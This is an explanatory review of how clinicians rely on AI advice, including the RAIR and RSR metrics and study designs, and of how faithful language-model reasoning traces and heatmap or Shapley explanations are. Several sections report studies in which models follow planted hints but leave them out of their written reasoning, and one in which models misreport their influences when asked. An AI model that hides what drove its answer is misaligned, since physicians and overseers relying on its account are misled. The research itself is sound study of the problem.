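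Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not establish whether it is. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted a system more were also more likely to report that their trust matched its performance. But people who overestimate a system would also report that their trust matches its performance. Rehman acknowledges that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration and that the survey cannot show whether anyone's reliance was appropriate.

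### Answering before and after the advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance by having each participant answer a question alone, see the model's advice, and answer again. They count only the cases in which the participant and the model disagreed at first and one of them was right. If both gave the same answer and the participant kept it, the researchers can't tell whether she relied on the model or on herself.

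Two ratios summarise these cases:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the participant switched to the model's answer, out of those where she was wrong and the model was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the participant kept her answer, out of those where she was right and the model was wrong.

Perfectly calibrated reliance would give 100% on both. Suppose a clinician goes through 100 cases with these results:

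| Clinician's first answer | Model's advice | Cases | Clinician right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 78 |

Her RAIR is 14/20, or 70%, and her RSR is 4/10, or 40%. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, although she abandoned six right answers. Perfectly calibrated reliance would have raised it only to 90%, because in ten cases neither she nor the model had the right answer.

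Her gain in accuracy is a poor measure of her ability to recognise bad advice. She switched in 70% of the cases where the model alone was right and in 60% of those where it was wrong. If she had switched in the same number of disagreements chosen at random, her accuracy would still have risen to 76.7% on average. Most of her improvement came from the model being right twice as often as she was when they disagreed.

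She also did worse than the model, which was right in 80 cases. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the model together do better than either alone, so her reliance would not count as appropriate.

Simpler measures don't show these differences. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the system's advice, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts that advice. If the clinician and the model gave the same wrong answer in the last ten cases, her agreement fraction is 90% and her switch fraction is 67%, but neither figure shows the six answers she abandoned.

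RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features had influenced the advice, but a lower RSR than people who received no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how trust scores can stay almost the same when behaviour changes. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant result, while RSR barely changed. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it.

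### When advice improves accuracy

The 100 cases illustrate a general rule. Before the advice, the clinician's accuracy is

P(both right) + P(only clinician right).

Afterwards it is

P(both right) + P(only model right) × RAIR + P(only clinician right) × RSR.

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

change in accuracy = P(only model right) × RAIR − P(only clinician right) × (1 − RSR).

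In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.70 − 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.08. The rule assumes that the clinician keeps her answer when she and the model are both right, and does not find the right answer when both are wrong. But a wrong suggestion might prompt her to think of the correct diagnosis. Schemmer and colleagues treat such cases as collaboration, which RAIR and RSR do not measure.

The same behaviour can be harmful with a weak model and helpful with a strong one. The table keeps the clinician's initial accuracy at 70%, her RAIR at 70% and her RSR at 40%, and changes only the model:

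| | Weaker model | Model in the example | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy alone | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Only model right | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Only clinician right | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Clinician's accuracy with advice | 65% | 78% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy with perfectly calibrated reliance | 80% | 90% | 95% |

Per 100 cases, the clinician abandons 12 of her own correct answers with the weaker model and 3 with the stronger one, while she fails to adopt 3 of the weaker model's correct answers and 7.5 of the stronger one's. Unless her behaviour changes, rejecting good advice therefore becomes the more common mistake as models improve.

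Schoeffer and colleagues derive a related limit on how often a clinician can overrule a model without becoming less accurate than it is. For a model with 90% accuracy, the limit is 20% of cases. The model is wrong in only 10% of cases, so if she overrules it in more than 20%, more than half of her overrides are mistakes. For a model with 70% accuracy, the limit is 60%.

But behaviour probably would change. Lee and See describe experiments in which people, including experienced pilots, often missed the failures of reliable automation when they had other tasks to do. If the clinician's RSR with the stronger model fell to zero, her accuracy would still be 82.5%, well above the 70% she achieves alone. Average accuracy could therefore keep rising even if she stopped catching any of the model's mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those mistakes are, but the rule counts a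 missed heart attack the same as a missed cold.

### What each study design can establish

Researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR directly by asking clinicians for an answer before and after the model's advice. The first answer stands in for what the clinician would have decided without the model. It is an imperfect substitute because she might have changed her mind on a second look anyway. A comparison group that answers twice without advice can show how often this happens.

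Answering before seeing the advice may also change how people use it. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real decisions do not involve an independent first answer. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment in which committing to a judgement before seeing the advice reduced overreliance. An RSR measured this way may therefore be too high for a physician who reads the model's answer before forming her own opinion.

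*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used this design, asking participants for an answer before and after the advice, and 20 tested novices. The same methods can be used with physicians, but their results may differ from those of novices.

Randomised studies do not need a first answer from each clinician. Researchers assign clinicians at random to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' accuracy. This measures the average causal effect of providing the advice, but not how many wrong answers the advice corrected or how many right ones it spoiled, for the same reason that a drug trial cannot show how many patients the drug saved. If accuracy is 70% without advice and 78% with it, the advice may have corrected 8 answers per 100 and spoiled none, or corrected 30 and spoiled 22.

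Splitting the cases by whether the advice was right gives much more information. In the 100-case example, the advice was wrong in 20 cases. A group without advice would get 50% of these right, and a group with advice would get 20%. If wrong advice never leads anyone to a right answer, the RSR must be 20/50, or 40%, the same as in the three-step procedure.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it matters to measure responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there is no sign that the explanations helped people catch errors. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

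Good models make few mistakes, so a study that uses their ordinary answers may include too few errors to measure RSR well. With the stronger model in the table, only five cases in 100 would count towards RSR. Researchers can instead plant errors by writing wrong advice themselves or by selecting cases the model gets wrong. Trials with physicians have used this design. It gives a more precise estimate of how people respond to wrong advice, provided the planted errors resemble real ones and are not so frequent that participants become suspicious.

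The overall accuracy in such a study does not carry over to practice. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without highlighting, people's accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points after they saw the advice. At the model's normal error rate, the accuracy rule gives a rough estimate of a nine-point rise, assuming that people start out equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong and that their RAIR and RSR stay the same. The experiment shows how people responded to right and wrong advice, but it is not evidence that this model would make them less accurate in ordinary use.

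Observing physicians at work captures real workloads, stakes and error rates. Hospital software can record which suggestions they accept, but usually not what they would have done otherwise, and the right answer may remain unknown. Physicians also choose when to consult a model. If they consult it mainly for difficult patients, decisions made with its help could turn out worse on average than those made without it, even if the advice improves them. This is the same problem as confounding by indication in the records of treated patients.

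Incident records may not show some harmful reliance. Karraz and Shahin give the hypothetical example of a radiologist who uses software that detects 95% of lung nodules. If it misses a patient's nodule and reports nothing, she may look less carefully and miss it too. The record would then show only her oversight, because the software never gave a recommendation for her to accept. They have not measured how often this happens. A language model's list of possible diagnoses could reassure a physician in the same way if it omits the correct one. An experiment could detect this effect by giving some physicians the incomplete list and others no list, then comparing how often each group finds the missing diagnosis.

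## Written reasoning as an explanation

A physician can read a reasoning trace as a medical argument and check its facts and logic herself. She can also read it as an account of how the model reached its answer, but she cannot verify that account by reading it, because a fluent trace looks the same whether or not it reflects what produced the answer.

### How a trace can leave out what drove the answer

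A model produces the reasoning trace from the question, then the answer from both. In a causal graph, the question can therefore affect the answer through the trace or directly. If most of the effect is direct, the model would have given the same answer with a different trace. If the model answers before writing the trace, the trace plays no part in producing the answer.

Models learn to write plausible reasoning traces because medical text contains many case discussions in which a doctor lists findings and argues for a diagnosis. But neither pretraining nor later tuning checks whether a trace matches the computation that produced the answer.

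Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for a faithful trace:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step can change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else.
- **Completeness:** the trace discloses every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation.
- **Soundness:** the logic is correct.

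They apply the last condition less strictly because a model may reason badly. It is better to keep soundness and faithfulness entirely separate, since an explanation can be a faithful account of bad reasoning, as in the paracetamol example.

Readers can detect some unfaithful traces from the text alone. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without correcting the earlier figure. Other traces are coherent throughout, and researchers have to change the question or inspect the model's internals to find the fault.

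Many developers skip this check. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought from their abstracts and other excerpts. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims depended on the trace being a true account of the model's reasoning.

### Planting a hint

The simplest test adds a hint to a question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." If the model switches to B and its trace gives only medical reasons, the trace has left out a cause of the answer.

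Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 MedQA exam questions to three commercial models of 2025. With a hint that pointed to the right option, the models chose it 99% to 100% of the time. With a wrong hint, the results were:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 65 | 69 | 74 |
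| Mentioned the hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

Software searched the explanations for set phrases, so it may have missed subtle acknowledgements. The hint is so blunt that a model might treat it as an instruction, which makes following it less surprising. But a physician who read the traces of ChatGPT-5 or Gemini would still not learn why the answer changed. Claude acknowledged the hint more often than they did, but did not follow it less often.

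The researchers also tested a subtler cue by showing the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B. This had almost no effect. The models rarely picked B when it was wrong, so their explanations left out little by never mentioning the pattern. Barez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a cue of this kind lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%.

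The blunt hint matters in practice because physicians often type the diagnosis they suspect. Suppose a physician's suspicion is right 70% of the time, and typing it influences Claude as much as the hint did. Claude would agree with her whenever she was right and in 80% of the cases where she was wrong. Its agreement would raise the probability that she is right from 70% to only 74% (0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80)). If she left her suspicion out, and Claude were 86% accurate whether or not she was right, a matching diagnosis would raise the probability to at least 93%.

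Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of hint in *MedOmni-45°*, using 1,804 multiple-choice questions. They wrote 1,304 with a language model's help, drawing on textbooks and Chinese licensing exams, and took the rest from a public set. The seven types of hint included a user's suggestion, a supposed guideline, a highlighted option and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Each type came in two versions that favored different options. Another language model judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint, and people checked some of its judgements.

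The paper's formula defines faithfulness as the share of all hinted cases in which the model switched to the hinted option and its trace mentioned the hint. The reported scores cannot come from this formula. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored as high as 84%, which would mean that it switched in at least 84% of hinted cases, yet the researchers report that it resisted hints better than average. The scores are probably the share of switches in which the trace mentioned the hint.

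On that reading, QwQ-32B usually mentioned a hint that changed its answer, while GPT-4o did so only 20% to 30% of the time. GPT-4o was still among the models that resisted hints best, so a model can resist hints well and yet often fail to mention the ones that change its answer. References to a model's earlier answer seldom changed its answer, and the models mentioned them in their traces less than 10% of the time on average. The researchers left o4-mini-high out of this comparison because it often gave no explicit trace.

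Ji and colleagues also conclude that accuracy has a universal trade-off with safety, which they measure by combining openness and resistance. The evidence is weak. The correlation is −0.53 across seven models, whose accuracies all lie between 78% and 83%, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 22% of the time.

Newer models also leave hints out of their written reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 on general exam questions with wrong hints. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Among the models with full data, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These percentages include trials in which the model ignored the hint. Leaving out an ignored hint is not unfaithful, so the percentages make the models' reasoning look less faithful than it is.

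When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. He infers that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them, but the question was leading. When he instructed models beforehand to report any hints, they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. The same instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models more likely to follow the hints. A physician therefore cannot reliably find out what influenced a model by asking it.

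### Removing a stated reason

A hint test can only detect influences that the researcher planted. In another kind of test, the researcher goes through the reasons the model gave, removing each one from the question in turn and asking again. This is a paired-case test in which the researcher uses the model's explanation to choose which fact to change.

Afolabi and colleagues asked for up to five reasoning steps per question, each tied to an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction mark. The answer changed for only about 10% of steps, and accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points.

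They also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and take this as likely evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. But the reported figures for ChatGPT-5 imply that removals harmed more answers than they improved. The model first answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. Removing a quotation turned about 5% of the right answers wrong and about 33% of the wrong answers right. The researchers compared these two rates directly, although there were far more right answers to begin with. Per 100 removals, about 4.6 turned a right answer wrong and 2.6 turned a wrong answer right, which fits the 2-point fall in accuracy.

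*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six models, including GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma 27B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, using 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and counted a concept as causal if removing it changed the answer. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal by this test.

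The share was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398), and this held for all six models. Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and add plausible clinical reasons afterwards.

### When two findings each suffice

A low score on a removal test does not show that the cited reasons were false. Suppose a patient has a fever and a stiff neck. A culture of her spinal fluid grows meningococcus, a bacterium that causes meningitis, and a genetic test of the fluid detects the same bacterium. A model diagnoses meningococcal meningitis and cites both results. Either result is enough for the diagnosis:

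| Results left in the record | Model's diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Culture and genetic test | Meningococcal meningitis |
| Genetic test only | Meningococcal meningitis |
| Culture only | Meningococcal meningitis |
| Neither | Cause of meningitis unknown |

Removing either result alone doesn't change the model's answer, so neither counts as causal under the removal test and the explanation scores zero. But removing both does change the answer, which shows that both are real reasons. The test measures whether a finding was necessary given the rest of the record, and single findings are often unnecessary when the evidence is good.

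This could produce the correctness paradox even if every explanation were faithful. A model might count the findings for each diagnosis, pick the diagnosis with the most and list the findings it counted. In an easy case, the winning diagnosis has five findings and its rival has two. Removing any one finding doesn't change the answer, so the score is 0%. In a hard case, the winner has five and the rival has four. Removing any one of the five leaves a tie, and if the model then picks the rival, the score is 100%. The model is more likely to be wrong in close cases, so its incorrect answers will have higher scores than its correct ones.

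Two other results fit this account. The share of causal concepts rose with the difficulty of the question (a correlation of 0.408) and fell as a model's answers became more consistent between runs (−0.466). Bolla and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign of stable shortcuts, but a model's answers would also be consistent if it gave one diagnosis a much higher probability than the others.

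Removing all the cited findings at once would help distinguish the two explanations. The answer should change if it depended on those findings, and stay the same if it came from a shortcut that the trace doesn't mention. Researchers could also keep one cited finding and remove the others, much as the expected sufficiency measure removes all but one possible cause of a symptom.

Random variation may also raise the scores of incorrect answers. If a model gives its most common answer to a question in 70% of runs, two runs on the same unedited question will disagree at least 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of the time. A removal test that compares single runs would count such a disagreement as an effect of the removal. The score does not subtract this background rate, which is higher for uncertain answers, and uncertain answers are also more often wrong.

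Removing a concept from the question has no clear meaning when the question never mentions it. In the researchers' example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answers that she will have low parathyroid hormone, and among its reasons it cites DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. The case description never names the syndrome. The model inferred it from the findings. Yet the researchers report that removing the syndrome changed the answer, and they count it as a causal concept. Either the text didn't change and the new answer was random variation, or the edit removed the findings that suggest the syndrome and so tested those findings instead.

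To test an intermediate conclusion, researchers have to keep the question fixed and change the trace, for example by replacing DiGeorge syndrome with another disorder and letting the model continue. Afolabi and colleagues avoid the problem of missing concepts by requiring exact quotations. But their test also changes the question, and the model writes a new trace each time, so the test shows whether the quoted evidence matters but not whether the written reasoning does.

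Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as a reason to trust them. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the lists of concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Differences in wording could explain much of the low overlap. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%, although its written reasoning stayed fairly similar in meaning.

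### Estimating the effect of whole concepts

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method that handles random variation better. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrites the question without one of them. The tested model answers each version 50 times. The researchers then measure how far its distribution of answers moved:

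effect of a concept = Σ_y P′(y) ln[P′(y) / P(y)],

where P(y) is the probability of answer y before the edit and P′(y) the probability after it. The effect is zero if nothing changed. If the model chose A in 80% of runs and B in 20%, and now chooses each in 50%, the effect is 0.22. A removal can therefore register even if the most common answer stays the same.

The researchers also measure how often the model's explanations cite each concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between this frequency and the size of the concept's effect, taken across the concepts in a question. A model therefore scores well if it often cites the concepts with large effects and seldom cites the others. Because each question has few concepts and runs cost money, the researchers use a statistical model to pool information across questions.

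On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide and overlap (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the study does not establish that the older model was more faithful. The scores do suggest that the explanations were only loosely related to what influenced the answers.

One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low, she insists that she is fat, and she refuses fluids and meals. The model must choose her long-term treatment. Her mental status on arrival affected Claude's choice more than any other concept (an effect of 0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10), so a physician reading them would look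 for mistakes in how Claude used those concepts rather than in how it used her mental status.

How surprising this is depends on the exact edit. The sentence that gives the woman's mental status also calls her anorexic, and deleting that word would remove a strong clue to the diagnosis.

The method still has trouble when a record contains several findings that are each enough to support the answer. Removing the culture result from the meningitis record would barely change the distribution of answers, so an explanation that cited it would look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts are a problem and suggest changing several at once. For GPT-4o, all three of the cheerleader's concepts above had effects of 0.04 or less, and a correlation between such small effects is weak evidence of faithfulness.

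All of these medical tests use exam questions. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, October 2026) calls faithfulness the aspect of clinical reasoning that tests cover least well. The review found no test of faithfulness on long patient records, where a model's written reasoning could leave out far more.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes a trace unfaithful

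*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) disputes how hint tests define unfaithfulness. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to omit something. The paper argues that a trace that leaves out the hint may only be incomplete, and that the reasoning it does contain may still have contributed to the answer.

They first gave hints to three small open models on general reasoning questions. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful traces. In one, they replaced the trace with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, with a maximum of 60%. Where the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it. In another test, they altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a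 time. For the smallest model, at least half of the testable traces contained a step that affected the answer.

They also sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. They reasoned that if compression caused the omissions, sampling more traces should produce a mention. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance reached about 90% for one model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in hidden formatting or marked with black squares, sampling more traces made little difference.

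The 90% figure is less reassuring for a physician, who usually reads one trace. If 13% of traces include a hint, at least one of 16 independent traces will include it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a physician who reads only one will miss it 87% of the time.

Their last argument uses causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They report that a trace can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For example, a referral letter that suggests a pulmonary embolism might lead a model to write at length about the patient's swollen leg, and those sentences might then lead it to diagnose an embolism. The trace would then have contributed to the diagnosis rather than justified one already fixed, but it would not reveal why the model wrote so much about the leg.

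Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of it is still dangerous. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful, and Barez and colleagues do not require a trace to describe every computation. The evidence supports Zaman and Srivastava's view that a trace that omits the hint can still affect the answer, but such a trace is incomplete, as Barez and colleagues argue, because the hint changed the answer and was therefore a critical cause. Completeness matters more to a physician here, because if the referral letter is wrong, she needs to know that the diagnosis came from it.

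### What traces do to physicians' diagnoses

An unfaithful trace can still help a physician if it contains a medical argument that she can check. Experiments with physicians can test whether it does. In an early study, *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) showed three doctors a model's explanations linking patients' complaints to a diagnosis. The explanations made the doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis, although 5% to 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors.

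Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger randomised experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of picking from a list. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

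| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

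The randomisation supports the narrower conclusion that asking GPT-4 for step-by-step output led radiologists to better diagnoses. The researchers generated each format with a separate prompt, so the groups saw different advice as well as different formats. The advice was correct in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with the diagnosis alone and 13 with the list, counting only its first item. One extra case with correct advice could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, most of the 7.2-point difference. In one published example, a woman has a tumour of the eye that has spread. The step-by-step and diagnosis-only outputs correctly name melanoma, but the list of five leaves it out.

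After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the step-by-step group was still clearly more accurate than the group without advice. But its leads over the diagnosis-only group (7.0 points) and the list group (3.9 points) were no longer statistically significant.

Gains in accuracy do not show whether radiologists rejected more of the wrong advice. According to the trade-press article *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to more appropriate reliance, while the lists increased the risk of following incorrect suggestions. LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of the researchers work, also warns that short answers and bare lists can lead to misplaced confidence. But GPT-4 made different numbers of errors in the three formats, so each group had different wrong advice to reject. Some errors are easier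 to spot than others, and with only four to seven wrong first diagnoses per format, a few easy ones could change the result. A fairer comparison would show every group the same diagnosis, right or wrong, and vary only the explanation.

Xu and colleagues later published a study of skin disease in *Nature Medicine*. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that every kind of explanation made non-experts more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI, and that explanations from language models were especially persuasive. Deferring to the AI does not protect people when it is wrong. The study's title describes the effects on clinicians and lay people as "divergent", so the result for non-experts may not apply to physicians.

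## Explanations from input weights, comparisons and model internals

A reasoning trace is the model's own account of its answer, but software can also compute an explanation without prompting the model for one. It can vary the input and record how the output changes, find cases that the model treats alike, or read the model's internal values as it runs. Most of these methods are older than clinical language models, so researchers have tested the explanations on clinicians mainly with programs that read scans or predict risks.

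### Weights on the inputs

An input weight is a number that shows how far one feature of a case, such as the patient's age, pushed the model's output up or down. A common kind is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The software needs the model, one patient's case and a rule for leaving a feature out, such as substituting values from other patients. It then computes

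φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

N is the set of all n features, S is any group of them that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket averages these changes over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose a model like the one in the pneumonia project estimates the risk of death for an 80-year-old with asthma. With invented numbers, its estimates are:

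| Features the model has | Estimated risk of death |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Age only | 22% |
| Asthma only | 6% |
| Age and asthma | 12% |

Age adds 12 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes after asthma, so its weight is the average, +9. Asthma subtracts 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after age, so its weight is −7. The two weights add up to 2 points, the difference between this patient's 12% and the starting 10%. A clinician would typically see them as two bars, one pointing up and one down.

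The −7 describes the model correctly, but it reflects the intensive care that asthmatic patients received, not a protective effect of asthma. A physician would probably notice this mistake because the weight has the wrong sign. She would have no such clue if confounding produced a weight with the sign she expected. In the hospital with a thousand infected patients, a model that included the treatment but not the severity would give the drug a weight that raises the predicted risk of death, which looks plausible for a strong drug with known side effects.

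Shapley values solve one problem with removing findings one at a time. In the meningitis case, the culture and the genetic test were each enough for the diagnosis, so removing either changed nothing. Suppose the model gives the diagnosis a probability of 10% with neither result and 98% with one or both. A result adds 88 points if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so each gets the average, 44 points. But each would also get 44 points if one result alone raised the probability to only 54% and both together raised it to 98%. A physician who distrusts the culture therefore can't tell from the weights whether the diagnosis would be just as probable without it.

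### Long records and images

The formula needs the model's output for every combination of features, which means 4 outputs for two features and more than a million for 20. The median cancer record in Turk's study has 80,000 characters, or over 10,000 words, so software can only estimate the weights from a sample of combinations.

Even exact weights on single words would be hard to interpret. Deleting "no" from "no sign of metastasis" reverses the meaning, so the weight on "metastasis" mixes the word's effects with and without "no". If a record describes a tumour as HER2-positive in 15 places, deleting one mention leaves 14, so each mention gets only a small share of the weight. The physician would see thousands of faintly highlighted words. Grouping words into concepts, as Matton and colleagues did, makes the result easier to read, but the weights then depend on who or what chose the groups.

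A set of weights also explains only one number. A risk model produces one number, but a language model's answer may be several paragraphs long, so the software has to pick a target, such as the probability of the word "embolism" at one point in the text. The weights for that target do not explain the dose recommended two sentences later.

For scans, software usually displays the weights as a saliency map, or heatmap, which highlights the regions that most influenced the output. Grad-CAM, the most common method in imaging studies with clinicians, calculates how much small changes in one of the model's last image-processing layers would change the score for a diagnosis. The map shows where the influential region is, but not what the model detected there. A bright patch over the left lung could mark fluid, a tumour or an inserted tube.

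A heatmap can also look informative when the image had little effect on the answer. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) asked MedGemma 27B whether particular findings were present on chest X-rays. When a plain gray image replaced the X-ray, the model gave the same answer 85.0% of the time. Yes-or-no answers will often agree by chance, but even swapping in another patient's X-ray changed only 19.6% of the answers. Software usually scales a heatmap to its own brightest point, so it would highlight some region in these cases too.

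### Similar cases and smallest changes

Instead of input weights, a system can show a physician earlier patients whom the model represents with similar numbers, along with their confirmed diagnoses. She can then judge whether the resemblance matters. The model may have matched the cases on something irrelevant, such as the scanner that produced the images. The earlier patients' outcomes also depend on their treatment. If the closest matches for an asthmatic patient with pneumonia all survived, they may have done so because they all went to intensive care.

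Similar cases explain a language model's answer even more loosely. The model answers from its parameters and the text it is given, so cases that software fetches from a database afterwards do not show what led to the answer, though they give the physician additional evidence to consider.

Another kind of comparison gives the smallest change to the case that would alter the model's answer. If x is the patient's record and f(x) is the answer, the software looks for a record x′ that

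minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where d measures how different the two records are. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, although it concerns the model's answer and not what would have happened to the patient.

Suppose the hospital admits patients whose estimated risk is at least 15%. The model estimates the 80-year-old's risk at 12%, so it would send her home. Removing asthma from her record raises the estimate to 22%. The explanation would be "This patient would be admitted if she did not have asthma", which shows the mistake more clearly than a weight of −7.

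A physician may read "The model would not predict a stroke if the upper blood pressure were 130 instead of 165" as a reason to prescribe a blood-pressure drug. Treatment may well be right, but the explanation is not evidence for it, because the software changed one number and kept the rest of the record fixed. A drug can have other effects on the body, and it cannot undo 20 years of damage to the arteries. The physician needs to know the probability of a stroke if treatment lowers the pressure, P(stroke | do(lower the pressure)). Estimating it requires a trial or a properly adjusted analysis.

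The result also depends on how the software measures difference. Someone has to decide whether a ten-year change in age is larger than one extra symptom, and several changes may be equally small. Without restrictions, the search can produce a patient who could not exist.

A physician can make a rough comparison of this kind with any language model by asking a question several times with a fact included and several times with it deleted.

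### What clinicians did with heatmaps and comparisons

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure with a model's predictions. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With image explanations added, the drop was 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance, so the explanations gave clinicians little or no protection from the biased model.

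A review of 51 imaging studies points the same way. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched for studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 51, 37 used weights of some kind, mostly heatmaps, and 11 used examples or comparisons. The review describes these results among others:

| Participants | Explanation | Result |
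|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain MRI | Heatmap | Accuracy 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI, 88.5% with AI and heatmap |
| 28 clinicians, breast cancer | Increasingly detailed, including tumour location | Less accurate than with the simplest display |
| 45 emergency physicians, chest X-rays during real work | Heatmap | Did not change their diagnoses |
| 92 radiologists | Heatmap drawn by the researchers | No less reliance on wrong advice |
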